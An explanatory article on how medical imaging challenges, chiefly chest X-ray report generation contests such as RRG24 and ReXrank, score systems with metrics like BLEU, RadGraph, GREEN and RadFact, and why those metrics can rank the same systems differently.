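# Leaderboards in medical imaging challenges: how systems are ranked when the scores conflict

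## What a medical imaging challenge ranks

A medical imaging challenge, or shared task, is a competition in which many teams build software for the same task and the organisers score every system in the same way. The task may be to outline a tumour on a scan, detect a disease, or write the report that a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) would write. The organisers publish the results as a leaderboard, a table that ranks the systems by a score. According to Euro-BioImaging's *Grand Challenge*, an introduction to one of the main platforms for these contests, the organisers provide a training dataset, a test dataset, a description of the task and the metrics. A metric is a rule that turns a system's output into a number.

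Challenges exist because separate studies are hard to compare. If two research groups choose their own test images and scoring software, the gap between their published results may come from the measurement rather than the systems. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation*, give the example of BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are. Earlier studies had used different versions of it, so their scores were not comparable.

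### One chest X-ray, from image to table

Xu and colleagues ran RRG24 (Radiology Report Generation 2024), a contest in generating reports on chest X-rays, from Stanford University. Its steps are typical. Suppose one test case is a patient with a cough whose X-ray shows pneumonia at the base of the right lung. A hospital radiologist has already read the image and written a report. The organisers set that report aside as the reference, against which they will compare every generated one.

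Each team's system receives the image, or several if the hospital took front and side views, and writes the two main sections of a report, Findings and Impression. According to the patient guide *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report* (2024), reviewed by committees of three American radiology societies, the Findings record what the radiologist saw in each area of the body and whether it looked normal, and the Impression summarises the most important findings, gives possible causes and recommends any follow-up. For the patient with the cough, the Findings might mention a hazy patch low in the right lung, a clear left lung, a heart of normal size and no fluid around the lungs. The Impression might be a single line, "right lower lobe pneumonia", with advice to repeat the X-ray in a few weeks.

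Stanford AIMI's *Shared task on Large-Scale Radiology Report Generation* had separate leaderboards for the Findings and Impression sections, and a team could use one system for both or a different system for each. The choice of section matters because doctors do not read the two equally. *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,253 French physicians about reports on CT and MRI scans. About 81% always read the conclusion, which corresponds to the Impression, and 37.5% always read the Findings. The gap is wide, but the percentages are rough because only 7.4% of the physicians who received the questionnaire answered it, and most of those were under 35.

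Contests tend to focus on the Findings section. According to *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026), ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, had 29 models in its Findings table in September 2026 and 9 in its table for Findings and Impression together. A high rank in a Findings table is weak evidence of how well a model writes the Impression, the section that doctors consult most.

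Next, a script compares the generated text with the reference report. For RRG24, the organisers ran one script on all the systems and computed five metrics. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L measure how much the two texts share the same words in the same order, BERTScore uses a language model to measure how close the words are in meaning, and F1-CheXbert and F1-RadGraph compare the medical findings in the two texts. For most metrics, the script scores each test case and takes the mean.

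A system's mean score reflects its typical report, and a single dangerous report hardly changes it. RRG24's hidden test set held 1,063 cases with a Findings section. If one report in a set of that size fell from a score of 50 to zero, the mean would drop by about 0.05 points.

Finally, the organisers sort the systems. e-Health CSIRO, a team from Australia's national research agency, topped the Findings table of RRG24 with an overall score of 35.56. MAIRA, a team from Microsoft, followed with 35.08, and the last of the eight teams scored 20.83.

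### Training, validation and test data

Organisers divide their cases into training, validation and test data before the contest opens. Teams build their systems with the training data, and the software adjusts its internal settings until its output resembles the examples. They use the validation data, which some contests call development data, to compare versions of a system and pick one. Organisers then rank the systems by their scores on the test data. A system could score well on the training data by memorising the examples, and a version could score well on the validation data because it happened to suit those cases.

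RRG24 drew on five public collections of chest X-rays, the largest of which, MIMIC-CXR, comes from a hospital in Boston. The parts differed greatly in size:

| Part of the data | Cases with Findings | Cases with Impression |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 344,394 | 366,413 |
| Validation | 8,839 | 9,331 |
| Public test set | 2,692 | 2,967 |
| Hidden test set | 1,063 | 1,428 |

Training and test data have to be separated by patient as well as by image, because one person may have several X-rays and a system trained on some of them has an advantage on the rest. For CXR-LT 2026, a contest on detecting findings in chest X-rays, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, removed the overlap between training and evaluation data at the level of both the patient and the examination. The quality of the labels can also differ between the parts. In this contest, software had extracted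 the labels of the 142,928 training images from old hospital reports, with some errors, while radiologists had reviewed the labels of the 1,620 development and 1,400 test images for the main task. Expert time is scarce, so organisers tend to use it on the data that decide the ranking.

### Who runs the contests

Many of the best-known challenges belong to the yearly conference MICCAI (Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention). Under MICCAI's *Call for Challenges* for 2026, organisers submitted proposals, which a committee judged on their likely impact, relevance and quality of design. The conference deposits the full design of each accepted challenge in Zenodo, a public archive, and the organisers must justify any later change to the metrics or the ranking and get it approved. This rule makes it harder to choose a ranking method after seeing who would win.

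The Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum (CLEF) combines a peer-reviewed conference with "labs" that run contests on information access. Its ImageCLEF lab covers images. RRG24 was part of BioNLP, a workshop on biomedical language processing held alongside the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

Conferences host the challenges, but the technical work often takes place on the website Grand Challenge, which listed 420 challenges and more than 137,000 users in autumn 2026. A group at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands wrote most of its software. Organisers can use it to distribute data, register teams, run the scoring and keep several leaderboards for the phases of one contest. According to Grand Challenge's *Challenges* page, teams can also upload the program itself, packaged to run on another computer, so the organisers don't have to hand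 out the test images.

Besides RRG24, six contests supply most of the evidence on how rankings behave.

- ReXrank is a standing leaderboard, and Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, describe the challenge it held from December 2024 to March 2025, with 24 systems, eight metrics and a private test set of 10,000 examinations from 67 American sites.
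- ImageCLEFmedical Caption, whose tenth edition ImageCLEF (2025) announced for 2026, asks for captions to radiology images from journal articles and ranks teams by an average over six metrics.
- VLM3D moves from flat X-rays to three-dimensional scans: for the 2026 edition, Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2026), in *VLM3D*, planned tasks on chest CT and brain MRI, report writing among them, with a closed test set from Boston University.
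- REG 2025 concerned pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, and Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation*, report that 24 teams submitted final systems, after training on 8,494 slides with their reports.
- ODIN 2026 covers dentistry, and Bolelli, Ben-Hamadou and colleagues, in *ODIN2026 Challenge*, set two tasks: planning reports for jaw surgery from three-dimensional X-ray scans, and orthodontic reports from scans and photographs of the mouth.
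- CXR-LT 2026 asks for no prose at all, and is useful here as a comparison.

### Fixed answers and free text

In the main task of CXR-LT 2026, a system must judge for each X-ray whether each of 30 findings, such as a fracture, is present. The radiologists' label is yes or no, and the system returns a probability. For each finding, the script measures how consistently the system gave higher probabilities to images that show it than to images that do not, then averages the results over all 30. This mean average precision alone decides the rank. Dong and colleagues also published several other measures, so a system gets more than one score even though the answers are fixed. All of these scores are based on the same labels, and a system's choice of words does not affect them.

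Yes-or-no questions are easier to score than prose, but they can be hard to answer. Two radiologists independently read 159 candidate images for an additional test set on rare findings and disagreed on 53. A third, more experienced radiologist settled those cases. The organisers had picked the images for rare and difficult findings, so radiologists presumably disagree less often in everyday practice. Still, one radiologist usually writes a reference report, without a second reader.

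Free text adds another difficulty, since two radiologists who agree completely about an image may write very different reports. One may list every normal structure, while another writes only "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality". Jeong and colleagues sorted such differences into four groups: organisation, completeness of findings, level of detail, and word choice. They had a language model rewrite reference reports in another accepted style while keeping the medical content. Thirteen radiologists checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports. They found no difference that would change a patient's care in 98.8% of the pairs, and judged the rewritten report as realistic as the original in 92.7%.

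Jeong and colleagues compared nine systems on MIMIC-CXR with RadCliQ-v1, a metric that combines several others. When they condensed the normal findings in the reference reports, Libra fell from first place to second and CheXOne rose from third to first, although the patients and systems were the same. This is the paper's headline example, and other rewrites may well have changed the ranking less, but it shows that a system's rank can depend partly on whether it happens to match the reporting style of the hospital that supplied the references.

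Scoring a generated report against a radiologist's report has two further limits. *How to Read Your Chest X-ray Report* notes that when a report doesn't mention an area of the body, the radiologist has usually looked and found no problem there. If a generated report correctly describes that area as normal, some metrics will lower its score because the reference has no matching sentence. Radiologists also compare the image with earlier ones and know why the patient came. A reference report may therefore describe a shadow as unchanged since last year, which a system that receives only today's image cannot determine.

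Organisers can narrow the range of acceptable answers in advance. For REG 2025, Lee and colleagues found that pathology reports from five hospitals in five countries differed in structure, terminology and language. They wrote new reference reports to a single template and left out anything a pathologist could not see on the slide. They also removed poor-quality slides and cases with an uncertain diagnosis, which shrank the collection by 15.4%. These steps make the comparison fairer, but the test then lacks the borderline cases on which a pathologist might most want help.

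### One order, several scores

Even when everyone accepts the reference report, different metrics can rank systems differently. The overall score in RRG24 was the unweighted mean of five metrics, and e-Health CSIRO won the Findings table. MAIRA scored higher on three of the five metrics, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and F1-CheXbert, but by less than half a point each. e-Health CSIRO led by more than three points on F1-RadGraph, which outweighed those three leads in the mean. If the organisers had ranked teams by the number of metrics they won, MAIRA would have come first.

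The rankings differed more on the private test set of the ReXrank challenge. Zhang and colleagues ranked the 24 systems by FineRadScore, which uses a language model to judge how much correction a report needs. MedVersa came first and MoERad-IU sixth, although MoERad-IU had the best score on four of the eight metrics. Ranking by BLEU would have put MoERad-IU first and MedVersa third.

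## How a generated report is scored

Metrics can rank the same systems differently because they calculate scores in different ways. Wording metrics (BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore) compare the language of the generated report with that of the reference report. Clinical metrics are designed to extract what each report claims about the patient and compare those claims.

Most metrics of both kinds use precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the generated report that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference that the generated report covers. A system that mentions only the one finding it is sure of tends to have high precision and low recall, and a system that lists every possible disease tends to have the reverse. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and lies closer to the lower one:

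F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Some metrics count words, while others count disease labels or whole statements. Most scores run from 0 to 1, though some contests, such as RRG24, multiply them by 100.

### BLEU and ROUGE-L: shared words

BLEU comes from research on machine translation and ROUGE from research on summarising text. BLEU counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each length n, the script computes p(n), the share of the generated report's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts no more often than it appears in the reference. BLEU-N then combines the lengths from 1 to N:

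BLEU-N = BP × (p(1) × p(2) × … × p(N))^(1/N)

The brevity penalty, BP, equals 1 if the generated report is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c and r are the word counts of the generated report and the reference. BLEU does not measure recall, so without this penalty a system could get a perfect score by writing only one phrase likely to appear in the reference.

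ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the generated report has c words, and the reference report has r words, then precision is L/c, recall is L/r, and F1 is 2L/(c + r).

Suppose the reference is "there is a small left pleural effusion" (fluid in the space around the left lung). The candidate "there is no left pleural effusion" is wrong. Five of its six words occur in the reference, so p(1) is 5/6. Three of its five word pairs do ("there is", "left pleural" and "pleural effusion"), so p(2) is 3/5. The candidate is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 7/6), or about 0.85. BLEU-2 is therefore 0.85 × √(5/6 × 3/5), or about 0.60. The longest common subsequence is "there is left pleural effusion", which has five words, so ROUGE-L is 10/13,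 or about 0.77.

Candidate B, "minor fluid at the left lung base", is acceptable, since a small effusion in an upright patient collects at the bottom of the lung. It shares one word with the reference and no word pairs. Candidate C scores highest even though it puts the fluid on the wrong side.

| Generated sentence | Clinically | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: there is no left pleural effusion | Wrong, finding denied | 0.60 | 0.77 |
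| B: minor fluid at the left lung base | Acceptable | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| C: there is a small right pleural effusion | Wrong side | 0.76 | 0.86 |

A single wrong word is harder to detect from word-overlap scores when the report is longer. If a generated report of 60 words matches its reference except that "left" has become "right" once, BLEU-2 is about 0.97 and ROUGE-L about 0.98.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RadSEM* that a single word indicating negation, side or whether a finding is normal can reverse a report's clinical meaning while most of the text still overlaps. Huang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *FineRadScore*, compare "there is a focal lesion" with "there is no focal lesion". Four of the five words match, so BLEU-1 is 0.8.

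BLEU-4, which RRG24 used, gives candidate A a score of zero because no run of four words in it occurs in the reference, which makes p(4) zero. Scripts avoid this by pooling the counts over many reports or by adding a small constant to them, and the score depends on which method they use.

### BERTScore: similar words

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms. A language model turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence, so words with similar uses get similar lists. For each word of the reference, the script finds the generated word with the most similar embedding. Recall is the average of these similarities. Precision is the same average computed for the words of the generated report, each matched to its most similar reference word, and the two combine into F1 as before.

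Candidate B should gain from this, because "fluid" is close to "effusion" and "minor" to "small". Candidate A also gains, because five of the reference's seven words appear in it, and "a" may be fairly close to "no", which plays a similar role in the sentence. The embedding of "effusion" depends on the words around it, so "no" shifts it somewhat, but averaging over all the words reduces the effect of that shift.

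Some BERTScore settings weaken the effect of a negation further. *Overview of ImageCLEFmedical 2025* (Damm, Pakull and colleagues, 2025) reports that ImageCLEF's 2025 caption contest used the recall form of BERTScore and weighted each word by its rarity in the test set. "No" is one of the most common words in radiology reports, so this kind of weighting gives it little influence on the score. The recall form also averages over only the words in the reference, so a generated caption could add an invented finding and lose almost nothing on this metric.

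Before computing BERTScore, ROUGE-1 and BLEURT (a model trained to imitate human ratings of text), the organisers replaced every numeric value with the word "number". This also hides numerical errors, since all three metrics score a 4 mm nodule and a 40 mm nodule as identical.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, tested whether wording metrics score a paraphrase above a text with the opposite meaning. They had a language model rewrite 847 report texts twice, once with synonyms that kept the meaning and once to reverse it. BLEU scored the synonym version higher for 11.9% of the texts, ROUGE-L for 11.7% and BERTScore for 14.0%, while choosing at random would give 50%. The likely reason is that reversing a sentence's meaning takes one or two words, while paraphrasing it changes many.

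In a similar test by Yang and colleagues on 599 texts, BLEU-4 chose correctly in 48.9% of cases and ROUGE-L in 47.3%. The gap between the two experiments suggests that the percentage depends heavily on how the rewriting was done. Neither experiment supports relying on these metrics to handle negation.

### Disease labels: F1-CheXbert and CRG

F1-CheXbert compares labels rather than wording. CheXbert is a language model trained to label chest X-ray reports for 14 categories, such as pneumonia, pleural effusion and support devices. The script runs it on both reports and computes F1 over the labels.

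This works much better on the example. The reference gets the effusion label and candidate A does not. Candidate B gets it too, provided that CheXbert recognises "fluid at the left lung base" as an effusion. But candidate C also gets full credit, as would "a large left pleural effusion", because the label doesn't include side or size. Findings outside the 14 categories, such as a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), don't affect the score.

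F1 over several labels also needs a rule for averaging. Suppose a system correctly reports 80 effusions, falsely reports 20 and misses 20, for an F1 of 0.80. It also correctly reports one fracture, falsely reports four and misses four, for an F1 of 0.20. The macro average weights the two findings equally and gives 0.50. The micro average pools the counts before computing F1 and gives 0.77, because the effusions outnumber the fractures. A high micro average can therefore hide poor performance on rare findings.

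*ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the same labels. Its SembScore treats the 14 labels of each report as a list of numbers and measures how similar the two lists are. It has the same gaps as F1-CheXbert.

CRG also starts from labels, but it weights the mistakes. Hamamci, Er and colleagues (2025) designed it for chest CT in *CRG Score* after finding that common accuracy measures favour systems that report nearly everything as normal. In their implementation, software labels each report for 18 abnormalities. The script counts the abnormalities that a system correctly reported (TP), missed (FN) and wrongly reported (FP) over the whole test set. It ignores correct statements that an abnormality is absent.

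Let T be the total number of labels in the test set and A the number that are positive. Every abnormality found earns w points, every one missed costs w points, and every one invented costs one point, where

w = (T − A) ÷ 2A

This value follows from a condition that the designers imposed: a report that mentions no abnormality and a report that lists all of them must get the same score. The raw score is s = w × TP − w × FN − FP, its highest possible value is S = w × A, and

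CRG = S ÷ (2S − s)

A perfect system gets 1, and both trivial reports get 1/3. The formula cannot go below 0.2, the score for getting every label wrong.

The published counts for CT2Rep illustrate the calculation. The test set had 54,702 labels, of which 10,535 were positive, so w is about 2.1 and a missed abnormality is penalized about twice as heavily as an invented one. CT2Rep found 1,561 abnormalities, missed 8,974 and invented 1,804. That makes s about −17,343 and S about 22,084, for a CRG of 0.359. The four systems in the comparison scored from 0.335 to 0.368, barely above the score of a blank report.

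This implementation of CRG does not account for side, size or severity, though its designers propose adding finer labels. A missed abnormality carries more weight when abnormalities are rarer. If 5% of the labels were positive, a system would lose 9.5 points for each one it missed. Because of this adjustment, a system that finds the same share of abnormalities and raises false alarms on the same share of negative labels gets the same score whether abnormalities are common or rare. CRG therefore doesn't show that a larger share of the abnormalities a system reports will be false when abnormalities are rare.

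### Entities and concepts: F1-RadGraph, RaTEScore and UMLS concept F1

F1-RadGraph measures how much the graph of a generated report overlaps with the graph of the reference report. The RadGraph model builds each graph by picking out body parts and observations, marking each observation as present, uncertain or absent, and linking these items with relations, such as an effusion "located at" the pleura.

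Two versions of RadGraph F1 are in common use. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), a review, describes one that averages the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations. The other, usually written RG_ER, counts an entity as correct if its text and type match and it takes part in at least one relation. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) calls RG_ER the less strict of the two.

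RadGraph's labels capture negation, but they don't match synonyms. Suppose it tags the example sentences as a person would. The reference has four entities ("small", "left", "pleural" and "effusion"). Candidate A has three, of which "left" and "pleural" match and "effusion" does not, because it is marked absent. The F1 for entities is 4/7, or 0.57. Candidate B has five ("minor", "fluid", "left", "lung" and "base"), of which only "left" matches, so the correct sentence still scores lower, with an F1 of 0.22. In the rewriting test by Zhao and colleagues, RadGraph scored the synonym version higher in 46.3% of cases, far more often than the wording metrics but still slightly below chance. CheXbert, whose labels ignore the choice of words, reached 66.6%.

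A model such as RadGraph can also misread a report. It was trained on chest X-ray reports. The F1-RadGraph score was developed for the Boston reports in MIMIC-CXR, and *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) warns that it may be less reliable on reports written in a different style.

RaTEScore tries to handle both synonyms and negation. A model extracts entities from both reports and assigns each to one of five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, absent abnormality and absent disease. Another model turns each entity's name into an embedding. For every entity in one report, RaTEScore finds the most similar name in the other, and lowers the similarity if the types differ, as they do for "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". It then takes a weighted average in which abnormal findings count for more than normal ones, repeats the calculation with the reports swapped, and combines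 the two results as an F1 score combines precision and recall. Zhao and colleagues used radiologists' ratings to tune the weights and the penalty for mismatched types.

In the RaTEScore paper's own test, the metric gave the synonym version the higher score in 67.0% of cases, hardly more often than CheXbert did. RaTEScore compares entities one by one, without the relations between them, so a report that swaps the locations of two findings may lose very little of its score.

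ImageCLEF's UMLS concept F1 uses the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a standard vocabulary that gives each medical concept a code, so different names for the same condition can share a code. A program called MedCAT finds the concepts in the generated and reference captions, and the script computes F1 over their codes. Damm and colleagues describe the score as depending on which concepts occur in the captions and mention no check for negation, so "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion" may well count as a match.

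### RadCliQ: a predicted number of errors

RadCliQ combines several metrics into one. Its developers took reports in which radiologists had counted the errors, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the count from the scores of other metrics. In outline:

predicted errors = b₀ + b₁ × BLEU + b₂ × BERTScore + b₃ × SembScore + b₄ × RadGraph-F1

Lower is better. The regression chooses the weights b₀ to b₄ so that the prediction comes as close as possible to the radiologists' counts.

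Accounts differ on which metrics RadCliQ combines. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues name the four metrics above, while *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation* (2023) describes a regression on BLEU and RadGraph-F1 alone, though the two may be describing different versions. In any version, RadCliQ is calculated only from its input metrics, so an error that changes none of them won't change the RadCliQ score. The result is also a single number, which doesn't show which finding was wrong.

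ReXrank averages RadCliQ-v1 over the test set and publishes the reciprocal, so that a higher score is better on every metric. This keeps the systems in the same order but distorts the gaps between their scores. A drop in the predicted error count from 2.0 to 1.9 raises the reciprocal by 0.03, while a drop from 0.6 to 0.5 raises it by 0.33. On the private test set of the ReXrank challenge, MedVersa had a reciprocal of 1.008 and MoERad-IU 1.018, which correspond to predicted counts of about 0.99 and 0.98.

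### Language models as judges: GREEN, FineRadScore, RadFact and AlignScore

Newer clinical metrics use a language model to read the two reports. GREEN, from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, prompts a model to list the findings that match and the errors of six types:

- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier image that the reference doesn't make
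- a missing comparison with an earlier image.

The model also sorts the errors into clinically significant and insignificant ones. The score is

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with four matched findings and one significant error gets a GREEN score of 0.8. Candidate A, on its own, has no matched findings and gets 0. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GREEN scored the synonym version above the version with the opposite meaning in 98.0% of cases, so negation is much less of a problem for GREEN.

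The formula doesn't weight errors by severity, so missing a collapsed lung and missing a small nodule each count as one significant error. A report with no matched findings scores 0 whether it contains one error or ten, and insignificant errors don't lower the score.

The model that scores the reports can also make mistakes. For the GREEN metric, Ostmeier and colleagues trained a small open model on 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports that GPT-4 had annotated, so that hospitals could run the metric without sending patient data to a company. The small model may have learned GPT-4's mistakes. Ostmeier and colleagues report that GREEN generalises to abdominal CT, while Hamamci and colleagues say in the CRG paper that it generalises poorly to CT. The CRG paper includes no comparison with radiologists to support this, so the question is open.

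FineRadScore also uses a language model, but it outputs a list of corrections. The model looks for the smallest number of lines to delete, rewrite or insert to turn the generated report into the reference. It rates the clinical severity of each corrected error, from one that calls for no action to an emergency.

ReXrank keeps only the severity rating of the worst error in each report, on a scale from 1 to 4, and publishes the reciprocal. A report with one emergency-level error therefore gets the same score as a report with five. If ReXrank averages the ratings before taking the reciprocal, as it does for RadCliQ, MedVersa's winning score of 0.475 corresponds to an average rating of about 2.1. LLM-CXR, the last of the 24 systems, scored 0.326, which corresponds to about 3.1.

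RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues introduced with the MAIRA-2 model, uses a language model to check whether the reference report entails each generated sentence, meaning that the sentence must be true if the reference is. The share of generated sentences that the reference entails is the "logical precision". The model then checks each reference sentence against the generated report in the same way, which gives the "logical recall". Invented findings lower the precision, and omissions lower the recall.

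Checking in both directions matters because entailment is not symmetrical. "Small left pleural effusion" entails "pleural effusion", but not the reverse, so a vague report keeps its precision but loses recall. On MIMIC-CXR, MAIRA-2 had a logical precision of 52.9%, meaning that the reference confirmed only about half of the sentences the system wrote, and a logical recall of 48.2%.

RadFact is not limited to a fixed list of findings or error types. But it gives each sentence the same weight, so a wrong remark about heart size counts against a report as much as an invented tumour. A true observation that the radiologist left out also lowers precision.

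AlignScore, which ImageCLEF uses, applies a similar idea with a smaller model. It splits the reference into pieces, looks in them for evidence supporting each claim in the generated caption, and averages the results. It doesn't check whether the caption covers everything in the reference, so a short caption that makes one correct claim can score well even if it leaves out the main finding.

### Severity, context and errors in the reference

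*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 small tests of what existing metrics miss. Each test presents several candidate reports, and three chest radiologists had to agree on the right order. A metric passes if its scores put the reports in the same order, or are nearly equal where the radiologists saw no clinical difference. The tests fall into ten categories of three, and the table shows how many each metric passed in five of those categories and in all ten combined.

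| Category | GREEN | RadGraph | CheXbert | RaTEScore | RadCliQ-v1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong measurement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Severity of the error | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patient's age and reason for the X-ray | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
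| Total (out of 30) | 10 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

These numbers need some caution because each category has only three cases, and the tests come from the developers of a competing metric, CRIMSON, which passed all 30. The cases were designed to be difficult and don't show how often such errors occur in real reports. Still, the row of zeros for the patient's age and reason for the X-ray is expected, since none of these metrics receives that information.

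CRIMSON takes the patient's age into account when it compares a generated report with a reference report. A language model extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but would change the patient's care, 0.25 if it calls for no action but is worth recording, and 0 if it is expected or harmless. Calcium in the wall of the aorta gets 0 in a patient of 75, but may get 0.5 in a patient of 25, because it is unusual at that age. A report scores 0 if it calls everything normal when the reference doesn't, and below 0 if its weighted errors outweigh its correct findings.

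CRIMSON still treats the reference report as correct, as do nearly all the metrics described so far. The score goes down if the system finds a nodule that the radiologist overlooked, and is unaffected if both overlooked it. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, point out that no comparison of two texts can detect a finding missing from both.

The RadRef metric scores a report against the X-ray. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, estimates the probability of each of 69 findings from the image. A report that states a finding scores that probability minus 0.75, a report that denies it scores 0.25 minus the probability, and a report that doesn't mention it scores zero. If the estimated probability of an effusion is 0.9, stating it scores 0.15 and denying it scores −0.65. RadRef then gives more weight to the findings most relevant to the reason for the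 examination, and divides the total by the highest possible score for that image.

Scoring without a reference report depends on the image model. If that model misreads the X-ray, a correct report loses points. Report-writing systems use similar models, so a system and the model scoring it could also make the same mistake.

One of ImageCLEF's six scores uses a medical image model to measure how well the caption fits the image, without using the reference caption. It produces a single similarity value, which doesn't show which finding was wrong.

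### Versions and settings

A metric's name doesn't fully determine its value. Bannur and colleagues scored the same set of MAIRA-2 reports on MIMIC-CXR with several versions of the common metrics. The results, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Metric | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Single words (BLEU-1) | 46.0 |
| BLEU | Runs of up to four words (BLEU-4) | 23.1 |
| F1-RadGraph | Average of entity F1 and relation F1 | 34.6 |
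| F1-RadGraph | RG_ER | 39.6 |
| F1-CheXbert | 14 categories, macro average | 41.6 |
| F1-CheXbert | 14 categories, micro average | 58.1 |
| F1-CheXbert | 5 categories, macro average | 50.4 |
| F1-CheXbert | 5 categories, micro average | 59.1 |

Two papers could report F1-CheXbert scores of 58 and 42 for identical generated reports. Smaller decisions also affect scores. Bannur and colleagues counted uncertain findings as negative when computing F1-CheXbert, and converted the text to lower case for BLEU and RadGraph because both are case-sensitive.

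Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list further sources of variation in *RadEval*, a software package that collects these metrics. Researchers have computed BERTScore with different language models and different numbers of layers, with or without rescaling the result against a baseline, and have found RadCliQ hard to reproduce. RadCliQ has at least two versions, which are on different scales. Researchers commonly use version 0, according to *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025), but ReXrank uses version 1. MedVersa's RadCliQ on MIMIC-CXR was 2.71 under version 0, while ReXrank's figure under version 1 works out at about 0.91.

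Scores from metrics that use a language model also depend on which model is chosen. Huang and colleagues compared two models as the judge in FineRadScore. In reports where radiologists had inserted at least one missing line, Claude 3 Opus did the same 93.75% of the time and GPT-4 68.75%, partly because GPT-4 tended to rewrite an existing line instead. The choice mattered less for RadFact, where Llama 3, an open model, judged entailment correctly in 92.0% of test cases and GPT-4 in 93.2%. A commercial model's answers may also vary between runs, so Baharoon and colleagues averaged CRIMSON over five runs.

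Xu and colleagues scored every team in RRG24 with the same script, from the ViLMedic software library, so that any quirks in it would apply to all the teams. Those quirks may still suit one system's style better than another's. The organisers later scored the top two systems with GREEN as well, and e-Health CSIRO (36.9) again ranked above MAIRA (35.2).

Scores computed with the same code are comparable only if the systems also received the same information about each patient. Bannur and colleagues reported an F1-RadGraph of 34.6 for MAIRA-2 on the MIMIC-CXR test set. In the ReXrank challenge, Zhang and colleagues used the same published code for the metric and nearly the same cases, but reported 0.131 for the model, or 13.1 on the same scale. The most likely explanation is a difference in input. MAIRA-2 can use a patient's previous X-ray and report, which were available for 88.6% of the test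 cases in its developers' evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ReXrank did not supply earlier examinations consistently.

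## How far the scores disagree about the same systems

Scoring every team with one script makes the teams comparable, but the metrics can still conflict. The ReXrank challenge has the fullest record of these conflicts, because Zhang and colleagues published eight scores for each of 24 systems on four test sets. Eight of the systems were new entries from five institutions, and the other 16 were already on the ReXrank leaderboard. Every system wrote only the Findings section.

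### The same systems in different orders

The largest test set is the private ReXGradient collection, with 10,000 examinations. The table gives seven systems' scores on it, with their ranks among the 24 systems in brackets. An equals sign marks a tie, and higher is better in every column. A suffix such as "-IU" or "-MIMIC" identifies the system's training collection.

| System | 1/FineRadScore | 1/RadCliQ-v1 | GREEN | BLEU | RaTEScore |
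|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 0.475 (1=) | 1.008 (2) | 0.532 (3=) | 0.210 (3) | 0.527 (10) |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.475 (1=) | 0.963 (3) | 0.531 (5) | 0.205 (5) | 0.559 (4) |
| CheXpertPlus-MIMIC | 0.471 (5) | 0.778 (17) | 0.517 (7) | 0.154 (17) | 0.501 (18) |
| MoERad-IU | 0.468 (6=) | 1.018 (1) | 0.494 (11) | 0.227 (1) | 0.575 (1) |
| CXRMate | 0.466 (8) | 0.863 (12) | 0.550 (1) | 0.169 (12=) | 0.545 (5) |
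| VLCI-IU | 0.451 (18) | 0.894 (5) | 0.532 (3=) | 0.214 (2) | 0.571 (2) |
| GPT4V | 0.428 (22) | 0.629 (23) | 0.497 (10) | 0.075 (23) | 0.470 (22) |

The challenge ranked systems by 1/FineRadScore, which puts MedVersa, MAIRA-2 and Libra at the top. The top three are MoERad-IU, MedVersa and MAIRA-2 by 1/RadCliQ-v1, and MoERad-IU, VLCI-IU and CXRMate-ED by RaTEScore. CXRMate and Libra lead by GREEN, followed by MedVersa and VLCI-IU, which are tied.

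ReXrank has used two of these rankings. According to rajpurkarlab's *ReXrank Evaluation Metrics*, which documents the scoring code, the standing leaderboard ranks by 1/RadCliQ-v1. Under that rule, MoERad-IU would have won on the private test set.

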